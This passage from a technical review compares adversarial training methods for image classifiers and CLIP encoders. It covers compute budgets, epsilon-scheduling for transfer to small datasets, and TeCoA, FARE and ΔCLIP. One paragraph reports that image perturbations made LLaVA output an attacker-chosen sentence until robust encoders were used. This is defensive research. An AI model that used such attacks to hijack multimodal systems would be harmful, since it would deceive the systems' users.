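Networks with a convolutional stem still needed some standard training before adversarial fine-tuning, because no public checkpoints existed for the modified designs. Singh and colleagues used public weights for the other layers, initialized the stem randomly and ran 100 more epochs of standard training. Even with the public weights, the process therefore takes 250 passes per image instead of 150, enough for 83 adversarial epochs from scratch.

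In one of their main compute comparisons, Singh and colleagues conclude that their method gives more robustness for less than half the effective training compute. Their ConvNeXt-T with a stem reached 46.4% robust accuracy after 50 single-step epochs (100 passes), while Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% after 110 (220 passes). This comparison excludes the 300 passes used to train the public weights and the 100 used for standard training with the stem. Including them raises the total for Singh and colleagues' network to 500 passes, more than twice the total for Debenedetti and colleagues' network.

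Debenedetti and colleagues' networks probably started from random weights, since Singh and colleagues describe that group's runs at the larger budget of 8/255 as training from scratch. If so, they allow a rough estimate of what the checkpoint is worth. Singh and colleagues also tried the milder augmentation from *A Light Recipe* on two networks with a stem. The stem itself added 0.6 to 1.0 points to ConvNeXt-T and about five to ViT-S in their other 50-epoch runs from checkpoints, so we can subtract it:

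| Network, mild augmentation | From a checkpoint, 150 passes, with stem | The same, minus the stem's effect | Debenedetti and colleagues, 220 passes, no stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 45.3% | about 44.5% | 44.4% |
| ViT-S | 43.6% | about 38.6% | 37.9% |

After this correction, the two starting points give nearly the same robustness. Starting from the standard checkpoint saved about 70 passes in the adversarial phase, but training that checkpoint took about 300. The estimate is crude because the groups also used different attacks, weight decay and learning rates. Still, it suggests that Singh and colleagues' baseline from random weights, at 37.1%, was well below what a better recipe and somewhat more training could achieve.

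Experiments with delayed adversarial training come closer to a comparison at equal total compute. In Wang and colleagues' runs, 20 standard epochs followed by 80 adversarial ones took as much compute as 83 adversarial epochs and gave the same robust accuracy as 100. An equal-compute comparison would need a fully adversarial run of 83 epochs. That run would probably have been only slightly less robust than the 100-epoch run, so the standard phase is unlikely to have given a large advantage.

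### The best result from each starting point

On CIFAR-10, the early-stopped run that beat the ten-epoch result used about 100 epochs of adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show how robust a standard checkpoint would become with longer adversarial fine-tuning.

For ImageNet, the most useful comparison is between large transformers that had long adversarial runs:

| ViT-B | Adversarial epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
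|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, from a checkpoint | 50 | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, from a checkpoint, with stem | 50 | 74.4% | 52.6% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, apparently from random weights | 300 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| Singh and colleagues, from a checkpoint, with stem | 250 | 76.3% | 54.7% |

All four used two attack steps. The network from Rebuffi and colleagues beats the plain fine-tuned ViT-B by 3.5 points, with six times as many adversarial epochs. It is 1.2 points behind the fine-tuned version with a stem, which trained for 250 epochs. But the stem added 2.6 points to ViT-B after 50 epochs, so it could account for the whole difference. Any benefit from the checkpoint after such a long run is too small to see here.

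Small convolutional networks may be an exception. ConvNeXt-T reached 48.6% after 300 epochs from a checkpoint, against 44.4% in the best comparable run from random weights. But the checkpoint run also used 900 adversarial passes per image instead of 220, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the initial weights. Singh and colleagues also tried combining random weights with heavy augmentation in this network, and the attempt failed. If the two can't be combined, the checkpoint would have a lasting advantage, but the paper describes the attempt in one sentence without giving the learning rates, and a slower warm-up might have worked.

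### Does a better checkpoint help?

Jeddi and colleagues argue that networks trained on more data in the standard phase are better starting points for adversarial fine-tuning. Extra data in that phase raised their models' robust accuracy by 7.5 points on ImageNet, but only by 1.1 on CIFAR-10.

Singh and colleagues tested the same idea with ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes. They started from checkpoints that others had pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher for ConvNeXt-T and 0.4 points lower for ViT-B than with checkpoints trained on ordinary ImageNet alone. After 300 epochs, it was 0.3 points lower for ConvNeXt-T. All three differences are within sampling error. Mo and colleagues got slightly lower robustness on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-21k pretraining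 than with ordinary ImageNet pretraining.

These findings may not conflict. A ten-epoch phase can't change the network much, so the quality of the initial weights should matter more than it does over 50 or 300 epochs. Jeddi and colleagues also had more room to improve on their ordinary checkpoint, an older ResNet-50 with 76.0% clean accuracy, than Singh and colleagues, whose small initial networks were already at about 80% without any extra data.

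The perturbation budget may also matter. Jeddi and colleagues used a budget of 2/255, half that of Singh and colleagues, and a weaker attack. Under a small budget, a network keeps more of its clean accuracy, so improving clean accuracy raises robust accuracy by more. Their ordinary ResNet-50 kept 62% of its clean accuracy under attack. At the same rate, the better checkpoint's clean accuracy of 74.5% would give 46.1% robust accuracy, three points more than the ordinary one. The actual figure was 50.5%, so higher clean accuracy explains less than half of the gain. The obvious test is to fine-tune both kinds of checkpoint for ten epochs and for 50, with everything else unchanged, and run AutoAttack on all of them, but nobody has done this yet.

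Croce and Hein's study of architectures gives another reason to doubt that clean accuracy predicts robustness after adversarial training. Two of their modified ResNets had 73.9% clean accuracy before adversarial training, but after 16 epochs of it, one had 29.1% robust accuracy and the other 35.5%. The main difference between them was the activation function, which had hardly any effect on clean accuracy.

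Even a fairly weak checkpoint can give a good result if the adversarial phase is long enough. Croce and Hein's ConvNeXt-T started at only 71.8% clean accuracy but reached 46.2% robust accuracy after 100 epochs, apparently without heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues' stronger checkpoint reached 41.6% after 50 epochs with simple cropping. Someone with spare compute would probably do better to use it for more adversarial epochs than for further standard training.

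### The leading models

Researchers commonly use RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, to find the most robust networks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still used it as the reference for the state of the field. Adversarial training that starts from standard checkpoints has produced record results on ImageNet. In 2022, Mo and colleagues reported 38.61% robust accuracy for a Swin-B trained this way, just above the leaderboard's best figure of 38.14%. A year later, Singh and colleagues reached 56.3% with a large ConvNeXt and 57.3% with a version tested on slightly larger images. Both had 250 epochs of adversarial training after their standard training.

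The leaderboard ranks networks by accuracy under attack, so a high rank in 2025 or 2026 does not by itself show whether a network started from random weights, a standard checkpoint or a robust one. The entries also differ in size, training data and total compute. Using a current leader as evidence for fine-tuning would require checking its initial weights and comparing it with the same network trained from random weights.

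## Fine-tuning a standard checkpoint to a new task

In most of the comparisons so far, the standard checkpoint could already recognize the target classes when adversarial training began. Someone who downloads an ImageNet network to recognize aircraft types has a harder problem, because the network also has to learn new classes, starting with an untrained output layer.

The new task often has few training examples. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, 2025) uses dataset splits with 1,020 training images for 102 classes of flowers and 3,334 for 100 classes of aircraft. That is about 10 and 33 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A large network can't learn good visual features from so little data, so they have to come from the checkpoint. If adversarial training damages those features early on, the network can hardly relearn them.

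### The case for a robust checkpoint

Several groups concluded that the checkpoint itself had to be robust. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a WRN-28-10 adversarially on a version of ImageNet shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, then fine-tuned it adversarially for five epochs. The model's accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.8% and 24.3% for adversarial training from random weights. Clean accuracy hardly changed. When they trained only the output layer on attacked images, robust accuracy was still 46.6% and 26.1%. Much of the robustness therefore came from the checkpoint. They write that pretraining without an attack gave no substantial robustness, but they give no figures.

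The gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller than it looks. The baseline matches the figures Mądry and colleagues had published, but Rice and colleagues later reached 57.7% by early-stopping a network of the same design, without pretraining. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, their best early-stopped result was 28.1%, so robust pretraining probably did help there.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, fine-tuned a robust and a standard ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet, to CIFAR-10 and to Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects in 257 categories. The standard checkpoint did considerably worse under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their method passes half of each batch through a copy of the network that shares its weights but normalizes its signals with averages stored during robust pretraining. It added an average of 1.21 points of robust accuracy over five datasets. They did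 not try it on standard checkpoints because they considered robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness", as quoted by Ngnawé and colleagues.

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) first trained the randomly initialized output layer alone on attacked images, with the rest of the network frozen, and then fine-tuned all the layers. Training the output layer on unmodified images instead lowered robustness by 2.48 points. With a standard checkpoint, the first stage fails badly, presumably because no output layer can classify correctly from features that the attacker can change almost at will.

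Even a robust checkpoint can lose much of its robustness during fine-tuning. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a robust Swin transformer to classify 120 dog breeds at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Fine-tuning all the layers with a randomly initialized output layer gave 39.3% robust accuracy, and the two-stage method gave 64.6%. The second stage also used a default learning rate ten times lower, so starting with a trained output layer may account for only part of the gain. Training the output layer alone gave 69.0%, so updating the other layers lowered robust accuracy. ImageNet already contains many dog breeds, which makes this an easy case for frozen features.

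Robust pretraining is attractive because one compute-intensive run could serve many tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for a simplified model, in which an adversarially pretrained network adapts to new tasks from unmodified examples and is asymptotically as robust as possible on each. The proof covers a linear transformer and classes with Gaussian-distributed data, which are much simpler than photographs.

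### Late starts under a fixed budget

Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether standard checkpoints are unsuitable. They used six: ViT-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B, ResNet-50, and a ViT and a ConvNeXt pretrained with CLIP, which uses images paired with captions. They gave the CLIP networks an ordinary output layer and did not try to preserve CLIP's ability to recognize classes from text. They fine-tuned each network for 50 epochs on Caltech-256 and on four datasets with similar-looking classes: aircraft variants, car models, bird species and dog breeds. The training attack (seven steps) and the test attack (ten steps) both used a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

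Adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation budget often gave much lower clean accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning of the same checkpoint, which Ngnawé and colleagues call suboptimal transfer. In a study of Swin and ViT with budgets from 1/255 to 9/255, even the smallest budget lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points, and 4/255 always lowered it by at least 10. In the worst cases, clean accuracy ended below 5%.

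The validation curves suggest that final accuracy is lower because learning starts late. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. With an attack at 4/255, it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars and only after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues measure this delay as the number of epochs until validation accuracy on unmodified images passes 5%. The delay grew with the attack budget, and some runs never passed 5%. The correlation between the length of the delay and the loss of final accuracy was above 90%.

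The learning rate probably makes a late start worse, because it follows a cosine curve down towards zero after a short warm-up. On a plain cosine curve over 50 epochs, 61% of the summed learning rate is still to come at epoch 10, but only 18% at epoch 25 and 10% at epoch 30. A network that starts learning about aircraft after epoch 30 can therefore change little. Ngnawé and colleagues do not settle whether the delay itself causes the poor result or whether damaged features cause both the delay and the poor result. A longer run, or one that raises the rate again once learning begins, would help to show which explanation is right.

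### Raising the budget gradually

Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and increases the budget in a straight line to the target $\varepsilon_g$. The budget in epoch $t$ is $\varepsilon(t) = \alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$, with

$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[4pt] \dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[8pt] 1 & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$ based on the most difficult case, Swin on Aircraft, and used the same values everywhere. In that case, the network needed 11 epochs to reach 90% of its final validation accuracy. The average delay under a fixed budget was about 37 epochs, so the schedule keeps the budget below its target for that long. With a target of 4/255, the budget is 1.6/255 at epoch 22 and reaches its full value at epoch 37.

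Other researchers had raised the budget gradually when training from random weights, which helped vision transformers but did little for residual networks. The main addition by Ngnawé and colleagues is the initial period with no attack. It also reduces compute, although they don't count the saving. Twelve of 50 epochs need no adversarial examples, which at $r = 8$ would cut training time by 21%.

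To compare networks with different balances of clean and robust accuracy, they define expected robustness as the average accuracy over all budgets up to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon \, d\varepsilon$$

In practice they measure accuracy at every multiple of 1/255 and average the results, giving each endpoint half weight. If accuracy falls roughly linearly as the budget grows, this average is close to the midpoint between clean and robust accuracy. A gain of ten points in clean accuracy can then outweigh a loss of nearly ten in robust accuracy. That is reasonable if attacks vary in strength, but an attacker who can use the whole budget normally will, and in that case robust accuracy at the target budget is what matters.

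The table gives four contrasting results at 4/255. Each cell lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy and expected robustness.

| Standard checkpoint and dataset | Fixed budget | Epsilon-scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.7%, 4.8%, 6.1% | 73.8%, 32.0%, 53.8% |
| Swin, Cars | 60.2%, 29.7%, 44.7% | 84.7%, 43.2%, 66.4% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 67.5%, 40.0%, 53.7% | 76.6%, 34.7%, 55.7% |
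| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.8%, 1.6%, 2.2% | 90.9%, 74.1%, 84.3% |

On Aircraft, the schedule made a useless Swin usable. ResNet-50, by contrast, had learned Caltech-256 reasonably well under the fixed budget, and the schedule raised its clean accuracy by nine points but lowered its robust accuracy by more than five. Its expected robustness still rose by two points.

The schedule gave higher clean accuracy and expected robustness than the fixed budget in all 30 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. The fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine combinations at 4/255, four of them on dog breeds. At 8/255, the fixed budget failed in almost every combination, and the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in 27 according to the paper's table, or 28 according to its text. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the Swin fine-tuned with the schedule by at most 1.2 points in four tests, so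 the gains don't depend on a weak test attack.

The fixed-budget runs may have been poorly tuned, though. Ngnawé and colleagues searched for the learning rate and weight decay with the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule, which should favour the fixed budget. But the search stopped unpromising trials early and lasted only 30 minutes per configuration, while a single full run took between 15 minutes and an hour. When accuracy stays near zero for 30 epochs, it is hard to tell a good learning rate from a bad one using early results, so poor tuning may partly explain the most dramatic failures.

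### Why a sudden switch fails here

The loss curves for Swin on Cars at 4/255 give some idea of what the schedule changes. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on unmodified images (the clean loss) and raises the loss on attacked ones (the adversarial loss). Under a fixed budget, both losses stay high and almost equal for about 20 epochs. A network that gives nearly the same output for every image would produce this pattern, because an attack has little to change. With the schedule, the clean loss falls first. The adversarial loss falls later, while the clean loss rises only slightly. Around epoch 37, the adversarial loss is about the same as with the fixed budget, but the clean loss is much lower. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that the two methods end in different local minima.

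The shape of the schedule turns out to matter a great deal. These are further results for Swin on Cars at 4/255:

| $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 5 (sudden switch) | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 (sudden switch) | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
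| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |

The robust accuracy for the fixed budget differs by two points from the paper's main results, and the two clean accuracies reported at 8/255 are 6.5% and 13.2%, so small differences in this table mean little. But the sudden switch at epoch 12 clearly failed, because accuracy dropped to its starting value and never recovered. A switch at epoch 25 ended at 0.8% accuracy.

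Delayed adversarial training makes the same switch on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy climbs within a few epochs. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. If the switch destroys features on CIFAR-10, the network can relearn them, since adversarial training works there even from random weights. The car dataset has fewer than 7,000 training images for 196 car models, so the network probably can't relearn the features it loses from the checkpoint.

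The optimizer may also contribute. Ngnawé and colleagues used AdamW, and at epoch 12 the learning rate is still near its peak. Unless they reset the optimizer at the switch, its first adversarial updates would be too large, as with Adam. Raising the budget gradually would give the optimizer time to adjust. Jeddi and colleagues and Singh and colleagues also went straight to the full budget, but they started with a low learning rate. Ngnawé and colleagues could test this explanation by resetting the optimizer and lowering the learning rate at the switch, but they report no such run.

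Their standard choice of $T_2 = 37$ also looks rather late. With a plain cosine schedule, less than 3% of the summed learning rate remains after that epoch, so the network hardly changes once the budget reaches its full value. Reaching the full budget at epoch 25 or 30 gave four to five more points of robust accuracy on Cars, with a small loss of clean accuracy. Results from one dataset and one network are not enough to recommend those values in general.

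Two alternatives to the hand-set schedule did less well. An automatic version starts raising the budget when validation accuracy levels off and keeps raising it until the last epoch. It came close to the hand-set schedule with Swin on Aircraft, reaching 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy. Drawing a random budget for each epoch, which targets expected robustness directly, gave only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, probably because large budgets come up too early.

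### Standard and robust checkpoints compared

Robust checkpoints usually still have higher robust accuracy. In Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments, a robust Swin with a fixed budget of 4/255 reached 74.0% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy on Aircraft. The standard Swin with the schedule had the same clean accuracy but 24.5 points lower robust accuracy. Using the schedule on the robust Swin raised its clean accuracy to 77.2% but lowered its robust accuracy to 49.9%, so the schedule helps less when the features are already robust.

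The gap is smaller on easier tasks. On Caltech-256, the robust ConvNeXt scored 67.1% and the scheduled standard one 61.5%. On Cars, the standard CLIP ConvNeXt beat the robust ConvNeXt in both clean accuracy (90.9% against 86.1%) and robust accuracy (74.1% against 68.4%). The CLIP model had seen far more pretraining data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust pretraining, but it does show that robust pretraining isn't essential.

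Heuillet, Ngnawé and colleagues made a much broader comparison, fine-tuning 40 pretrained checkpoints, five of them robust, on six small datasets with two losses and three procedures, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The procedures trained all layers for 50 epochs, all layers for five epochs, or only the output layer for 50 epochs. They limited training perturbations to 4/255 throughout. They tested every network on unmodified images, on common corruptions such as noise and blur, and with AutoAttack under three limits on perturbation size.

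One of the losses was ordinary adversarial training. The other was TRADES, which adds a penalty to the loss on the unmodified image:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted class probabilities, $x'$ is the attacked image, and KL measures how much the two predictions differ. Heuillet and colleagues set $\beta = 1$. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning all layers, the ten highest-ranked combinations of checkpoint and loss all used TRADES. Its first term trains the network on unmodified images from the start, which might shorten the delay that Ngnawé and colleagues saw with ordinary adversarial training. Neither paper combines TRADES with a budget schedule.

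A standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, ranked first, with an average accuracy of 66% over all datasets and tests. The best robust checkpoint, also a ConvNeXt-B, came ninth with 55%, but it was pretrained only on ordinary ImageNet. For a fairer comparison, the next table pairs networks of the same design pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. It gives their average accuracy after 50 epochs with the better of the two losses, calculated from the published totals.

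| Network | Standard checkpoint | Robust checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 39.3% |
| DeiT-S, a small transformer | 28.0% | 44.0% |

With equal pretraining data, neither kind of checkpoint is consistently better. These averages include clean images and common corruptions, on which a standard checkpoint may well have an advantage, so they don't contradict the large gaps in robust accuracy on Aircraft. More pretraining data seems to have helped the winning ConvNeXt-B, but the smaller ConvNeXt-T did slightly worse with ImageNet-22k (50.2%) than with ordinary ImageNet. The search for each configuration's settings lasted only 140 minutes, so tuning may explain some of this irregularity.

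In the five-epoch runs, robust checkpoints took the first four places, which fits Hendrycks and colleagues' experience with short fine-tuning, but all four did poorly, with averages between 14% and 26%. Five epochs also give far fewer updates on the flower dataset than on CIFAR-10. Heuillet and colleagues used batches of 1,042 images, so each epoch on the flower dataset provides about one update.

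Robust checkpoints also took the first three places when only the output layer was trained. Heuillet and colleagues recommend this as a low-compute way to predict which combinations will do well in full fine-tuning. Training only the output layer saves little time, though, because the attack takes up most of it. In Zhao and Bagchi's measurements with seven-step PGD, it took 12.0 hours, against 13.5 for the whole network.

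### Single-step attacks in fine-tuning

Using fewer attack steps saves much more. Zhao and Bagchi replaced seven-step PGD with FGSM without a random start. For a Swin on Caltech-256, standard fine-tuning took 2.3 hours, FGSM 3.9 and PGD 13.5. FGSM was 3.5 times faster than PGD when training all layers, and about four times faster on average when they included methods that update only some of the weights.

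Averaged over five datasets, the Swin's robust accuracy was only 0.39 points lower than with PGD at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Adding a random start did not help. The plain attack's stability here is surprising, because it failed completely when Wong and colleagues trained from random weights.

Zhao and Bagchi, however, used only robust checkpoints, a Swin-B and a ViT-B adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. Even from these weights, catastrophic overfitting began at a budget of 12/255 when they trained all the layers. Peak robust accuracy at that budget was 37.7%, about three points below PGD, and the gap grew to ten points at 16/255. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so someone who keeps the last one could lose much more. Training only the output layer was stable up to 32/255, but robust accuracy at that budget was only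 5%.

Single-step fine-tuning may be less stable from a standard checkpoint, since its features are not robust at the start. However, Croce and Hein, as well as Singh and colleagues, trained robust ImageNet networks from standard weights with single-step attacks. Those runs kept the original classes and used a budget of 4/255, so single-step fine-tuning from a standard checkpoint to a new task at 8/255 still needs testing. Epsilon-scheduling might make it more stable, because Zhao and Bagchi found that FGSM and PGD produce more similar perturbations when the budget is small.

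## Large pretrained vision-language and language models

Some standard checkpoints took so much compute that almost nobody could repeat the training, with or without adversarial examples. A common example is CLIP. OpenAI trained its image encoder and text encoder on 400 million image-caption pairs so that matching images and captions had similar vectors, called embeddings. For zero-shot classification, a program embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's, so it needs no training images for those classes.

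CLIP's image encoder has practically no robustness. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked it on ImageNet and 13 other datasets with a budget of 2/255, and accuracy fell to at most 0.1% on every dataset. Many systems use this encoder unchanged and so share the weakness, including LLaVA, which connects it to a language model so that users can ask questions about an image.

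Their remedy takes two epochs of adversarial training on ImageNet, which they estimate at about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. Counting passes gives a similar figure. CLIP's training processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, while two ImageNet epochs process about 2.6 million, each needing 11 forward-backward passes for a ten-step attack. Fine-tuning is about 5,000 times faster than an adversarial pretraining run as long as CLIP's if CLIP's original training is excluded, and about 11 times faster if it is included.

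### TeCoA and FARE

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. TeCoA freezes the text encoder $\psi$ and trains the image encoder $\phi$ to classify attacked ImageNet images. If $t_k$ is the sentence for class $k$, the loss for an attacked image $z$ with correct class $y$ is

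$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with the sentence embeddings as the output layer. No weights start from random values, which avoids one difficulty of adapting a standard checkpoint to a new task.

Mao and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, for ten epochs with a two-step attack at 1/255. They report that robustness rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues retested the network with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its robust accuracy at 1/255 was 35.8% on ImageNet and averaged 38.2% on 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had lowered its clean accuracy on those 13 datasets from 64.1% to 50.3%.

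They also trained their own version of TeCoA for two epochs with ten attack steps, so both runs used 20 attack steps per training image. Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose to 53.2%, but the average on the other datasets stayed at 38.2%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet reached 70.3%, above the original CLIP's 62.2%, because the network had trained on ImageNet labels. A high ImageNet score after TeCoA is therefore poor evidence that CLIP has kept its general abilities.

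Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in the TeCoA loss. It uses only the 1,000 ImageNet sentences, so it does nothing to protect other classes. It also depends only on the direction of an embedding, so training can change the length freely, and LLaVA and similar systems use the embedding with its length. Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text:

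$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder. The attack searches for the permitted $z$ whose embedding is farthest from the original embedding of the unmodified image $x$, and training reduces that distance. Since $x$ itself is a permitted choice of $z$, a small loss also keeps the embeddings of unmodified images close to the originals.

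Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this preserves zero-shot classification up to a limit. For any sentence $t$,

$$\left|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\right| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}$$

If fine-tuning moves an embedding by 2% of its length, its similarity to any possible class can change by at most 0.04. The prediction can still change if two classes were nearly tied.

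FARE training kept the encoder's embeddings closer to the originals than TeCoA training did. On 500 ImageNet images, an attack at 4/255 moved the original encoder's embeddings by an average squared distance of 904. After FARE training at that budget, the distance from the original embeddings was 82 under attack and 48 without one. After TeCoA training, it was 335 under attack and 293 without one, so most of the TeCoA change came from the fine-tuning itself.

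For the main comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, which LLaVA uses, for two ImageNet epochs with each method. They used a ten-step attack and tested 1,000 images per dataset.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust at 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, robust at 2/255 | 13 other datasets, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
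| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE keeps about seven more points of clean accuracy than TeCoA on the datasets other than ImageNet, but TeCoA is clearly more robust on ImageNet. When both are trained with perturbations of up to 4/255, their average robustness to attacks of that size on the other datasets differs by half a point, which is within sampling error. Both still lose a lot of clean accuracy. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and 22.5% with TeCoA after the same training at 4/255.

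The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.00001 over the first 7% of the run and then fell along a cosine curve. On ViT-B/32, a peak ten times higher raised FARE's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate to preserve CLIP's general abilities. Someone who needs only ImageNet classes would probably choose the higher one.

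They then put the new encoders into LLaVA without retraining anything else. With the original encoder, an attack at 2/255 made LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 attempts. With either encoder trained at 4/255, the attack never succeeded, even at 4/255. On unmodified images, the score for agreement with human captions fell from 115.5 to 102.4 with FARE and to 88.3 with TeCoA. The attack used 10,000 steps. A 500-step version succeeded in only 59% of attempts against the original encoder at 2/255, so testing with the shorter attack would have made even that encoder look partly robust.

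### Adversarial training from the start of pretraining

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP model called ΔCLIP with attacked images from the beginning. They kept CLIP's own contrastive loss. For a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and let $\tau$ be a learned scaling constant:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

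The attack changes the images so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match them to the right ones. The text encoder came from a standard training run and stayed frozen.

Training had three stages. The first used 5.12 billion images, counting repeats, at 112 by 112 pixels with a two-step attack. The second used 512 million at 224 pixels with three steps, and the last used 128 million at 336 pixels with four. The attack budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

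The table compares ΔCLIP with the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 4/255 under two of AutoAttack's attacks. ObjectNet has photographs of household objects in unusual positions. The last column averages the published figures for nine datasets, including Cars and EuroSAT, that are not variants of ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Cars | EuroSAT | Nine datasets |
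|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP at 336 pixels | 76.6%, 0% | 71.7%, 0% | 79.4%, 0% | 61.4%, 0% | 72.7%, 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9%, 42.5% | 39.6%, 13.1% | 37.8%, 8.5% | 22.5%, 6.5% | 47.8%, 23.3% |
| FARE | 70.8%, 35.4% | 43.9%, 9.7% | 63.8%, 12.7% | 18.2%, 11.1% | 56.6%, 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8%, 60.0% | 63.3%, 42.9% | 91.7%, 88.0% | 37.8%, 5.0% | 73.0%, 56.3% |

On average, ΔCLIP is about as accurate under attack as the FARE encoder is on unmodified images, and its clean accuracy over the nine datasets matches standard CLIP's. It leads in robustness on every dataset except the satellite images. Its lead over TeCoA is 17.5 points on ImageNet, which TeCoA and FARE were trained on, while its lead over FARE on Cars is 75 points. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that short fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet because the dataset lacks diversity.

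Comparing ΔCLIP with FARE is the most direct test of adversarial fine-tuning on CLIP, but the two models differ in nearly everything else too. ΔCLIP uses a network about twice as large, and its final images have more than twice as many pixels. It trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion web images, with partly machine-written captions and an extra captioning loss. Its last stage used twice the perturbation budget. Its adversarial training processed 5.76 billion images, compared with 2.6 million for FARE.

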